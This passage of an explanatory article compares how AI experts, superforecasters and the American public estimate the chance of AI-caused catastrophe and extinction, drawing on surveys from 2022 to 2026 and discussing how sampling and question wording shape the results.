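| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Bloomberg's figures for experts fall between the institute's own, as expected. The two accounts differ on how much rapid progress raises the risk because they use different baselines. The institute describes a fivefold increase from slow progress to rapid progress, while Bloomberg describes a rough doubling from estimates that assume no particular pace.

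The institute's article doesn't give the public's median for this question, so we can't tell from it whether the public was more or less worried than the experts. It gives all three groups' estimates for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

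The public may have given a lower estimate because it expects AI to improve more slowly. Each group was asked when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. The public may also have had different disasters in mind. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and someone who associates dangerous AI with killer robots might not think of a power failure.

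Superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than experts did, but gave mass death a lower one. In the panel's written reasons, some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, which may explain this pattern.

### What can be compared between 2022 and 2026

The 2022 and 2026 questions on catastrophe are close enough to compare. Both defined a catastrophe as the death of about a tenth of humanity within five years, and both covered the period up to 2100. The 2026 question specified deaths "directly caused by AI", which might exclude a war that AI only made more likely. It also covered four fewer years, but if the risk were the same every year, this would lower an estimate of 2.13% only to about 2.0%.

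| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 12% | 5% |
| Median superforecaster | 2.13% | 2.4% |
| Gap | 9.9 points | 2.6 points |

The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed by almost three-quarters, nearly all because experts' estimates fell. That fall may partly reflect who was asked, since the two groups of experts were very different. In the tournament, 42% of experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI catastrophe a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The 2026 panel had a broader range of experts, including economists and people from industry.

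A change of sample could therefore explain the whole fall from 12% to 5%. A real change of opinion would be surprising, because the AI Impacts surveys found that published researchers' estimates stayed level or rose slightly over most of the same period.

Superforecasters are easier to compare across the two studies because they qualify by their forecasting record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says that most of them were in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and that the others did very well on a public forecasting site. The individuals may differ between the studies, but they should be much the same kind of forecaster. Teamwork in the 2022 tournament probably made little difference to the comparison, since discussion there changed so few minds.

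The superforecasters' median moved by less than half a point, even after adjusting for the shorter period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the 2022 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. It is striking that superforecasters, like the published researchers in 2023, seem to have accepted that AI was advancing faster without becoming much more worried about catastrophe.

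That is odd, because the forecasters agreed that faster progress would make catastrophe more likely. They may have had more confidence in society's ability to respond than they did in 2022. Or the new sample may have been less worried to begin with, which would have hidden a rise among people who took part both times. Only comparing those people's answers from both times would distinguish between the two explanations.

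The public's answers from 2022 and 2026 can't be compared. The institute surveyed graduates in 2022 but a panel of the public in 2026, and the first table's only 2022 figure for the public on an AI disaster is for extinction, not the death of a tenth of humanity.

The institute has, however, asked all three groups one question about AI twice, in the summer of 2025 and between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Respondents answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

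| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from 264 people who answered both times, so new respondents can't explain the change. Superforecasters moved closer to the experts, but the public hardly moved, and the gap between experts and the public grew slightly, from 0.68 to 0.81 levels. The scale measures only how important a technology is. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to wipe out humanity could both choose level 10, so this doesn't show that experts became more afraid. The divergence also came before that summer's incidents, which may have changed the public's expectations.

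### How Americans answer when asked for a likelihood

In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. That same month, Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood and worry separately. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the answers of 2,444 adults, which were collected through the website Prolific and weighted to represent the country. Respondents chose among descriptions such as "slightly likely" and "moderately likely" instead of giving percentages.

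| Answer, April 2023 | Estimated share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Extinction from AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | 9% |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | 22% |
| Worry a fair amount or more in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% |
| Worry a lot or more | Under 10% |

The most common answer about extinction was "not at all likely" for both periods. In YouGov's poll that month, 44% called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely, twice the share in the other survey who called it at least moderately likely within 50 years. But YouGov set no deadline, so its respondents could have counted extinction in the distant future.

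Elsey and Moss point out that people could understand YouGov's question about concern as being about at least three things: how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. A woman who sees one chance in 1,000 that AI will kill everyone might call this not at all likely and still be very concerned, because a one-in-1,000 chance of eight billion deaths averages out to eight million deaths. She might also worry about AI only a little in daily life, because she has a job and children to think about.

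Worry about AI may not be mainly about extinction. Elsey and Moss found that expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with worry than believing it might wipe out humanity was. They suggest that losing a job may be easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may think more about a danger if they feel they can do something about it.

People might also hide their opinion for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check for this, the organisers asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The mean guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% gave that answer themselves. A few people may have understated their own fears, but respondents could equally have overestimated other people's.

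Rethink Priorities first asked for a percentage in a later poll of 2,503 Americans (Elsey and Moss, 2023), held on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the extinction statement. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* gives a median of 15% and a mean of 26% for the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. The most common answer was only about 1% (Rethink Priorities, 2024), but at least half of respondents answered 15% or more, and 15% is three times the published researchers' median of 5%.

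These percentages are hard to reconcile with the April answers, in which fewer than a quarter of people called extinction within 50 years even moderately likely. The longer period and the news may explain part of the difference, but someone who gives a 15% chance may also call it "slightly likely". The public sounds more alarmed than the researchers when asked for numbers, even though most people sound calm when they answer in words.

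The June 2023 figure and the graduates' 2% from 2022 were both for extinction from AI by 2100, but the sevenfold difference between them is weak evidence that the public's estimate rose. The 2022 figure came from graduates in two countries and the 2023 figure from a sample of all American adults, so comparing them can't show how large any rise was. The graduates' estimates also changed greatly with the format of the question. Taken at face value, the two figures would put the public slightly below the AI experts before ChatGPT and well above the published researchers after it, which would fit the jump in British fear between 2022 and 2023.

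### A gap in outlook is not a gap in fear

In a paired survey published in 2025, Pew Research Center asked AI experts and the American public the same question about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 56% expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of the public. The question didn't ask about catastrophe, so this 39-point gap isn't evidence that the public fears catastrophe and experts don't.

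Pew did not ask about catastrophe. Someone may think AI will probably benefit the country and still see a 5% chance of disaster. That person is more hopeful about AI, but also more worried about extinction, than someone who thinks it will make work duller and friendships weaker but doesn't believe it could kill anyone.

In the institute's 2026 panel, the public was gloomier than the experts about AI in general but less worried about a major AI disaster. In the April and May survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. In the next survey, only weeks later, the public gave the lowest chance of a major AI disaster among the same three groups.

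Much of the public's pessimism seems to concern everyday life. About two-thirds of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and experts were just as pessimistic. On making difficult decisions, 39% of the public thought AI would make people worse and 37% thought it would make them better, while 58% of experts expected people to get better.

The gap between experts and the public also looks smaller in the institute's survey than in Pew's, but probably because of the samples or the answer options. Experts' answers were almost the same in both, at 57.5% and 56%, while the public's were 42% and 17%, so the gap was about 16 points in the institute's survey and 39 in Pew's. A surge of public optimism is unlikely to explain this, since Pew's own question about daily life found Americans slightly more uneasy in 2026 than in 2025. People willing to answer repeated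 forecasting surveys about AI may simply be more interested in it, and like it more, than most people.

Wording alone might produce a gap as large as the 39 points between Pew's experts and the public. Early in 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities found 48%, which is also a 39-point difference. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from. Elsey and Moss weren't sure which differences between the polls mattered most.

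### Who counts as an expert

The table lists the questions that the institute and Pew asked more than one group. The last column compares the public with the experts, not with the superforecasters.

| Question | Date | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | June to October 2022 | 3% | 0.38% | 2% (graduates) | Public slightly less worried |
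| Year of human extinction, any cause | June to October 2022 | 6261 | 15,000 | 2500 (graduates) | Public more pessimistic |
| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | June to October 2022 | 12% | 2.13% | – | Unknown |
| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | May to June 2026 | 5% | 2.4% | – | Unknown |
| Chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | May to June 2026 | 62% | 70% | 35% | Public less worried |
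| Size of AI's effect by 2040, average level | Summer 2025, then April to May 2026 | 7.86, then 8.06 | 7.50, then 7.89 | 7.18, then 7.25 | Public expects a smaller effect, and the gap grew slightly |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | Published in 2025 | 56% | Not asked | 17% | Public gloomier |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | April to May 2026 | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% | Public gloomier |

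Only the first row compares public and expert estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. In that row, the public's estimate is higher than some experts' and lower than others'.

The American public also looks considerably more worried than published AI researchers in surveys from 2023, although the questions weren't identical. The public's median estimate in June was 15%. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts that year gave a median of 5% on the version closest to the public's question, which had a limit of 100 years. That version also counted permanent disempowerment, which should have made the researchers' estimates higher.

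This result would reverse if the experts were safety specialists, who have given estimates above the public's 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned experts in its project, where forecasters argued for eight weeks in the spring of 2023, finished with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Attendees at the 2026 safety summit gave 25%, but their question covered a broader outcome and didn't specify AI as the cause.

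A journalist could therefore use the same American figure to report, in good faith, either that Americans feared AI far more than experts did or that they feared it less.

On the 38 tournament questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well, and both did much better than the educated public. The results don't show which of the first two groups should count as the experts, but they are some reason to give less weight to the public's percentages. However, those questions covered events within about three years, and someone who is good at predicting the next three years of AI may be no better than others at judging whether it will have killed a tenth of humanity by 2100.
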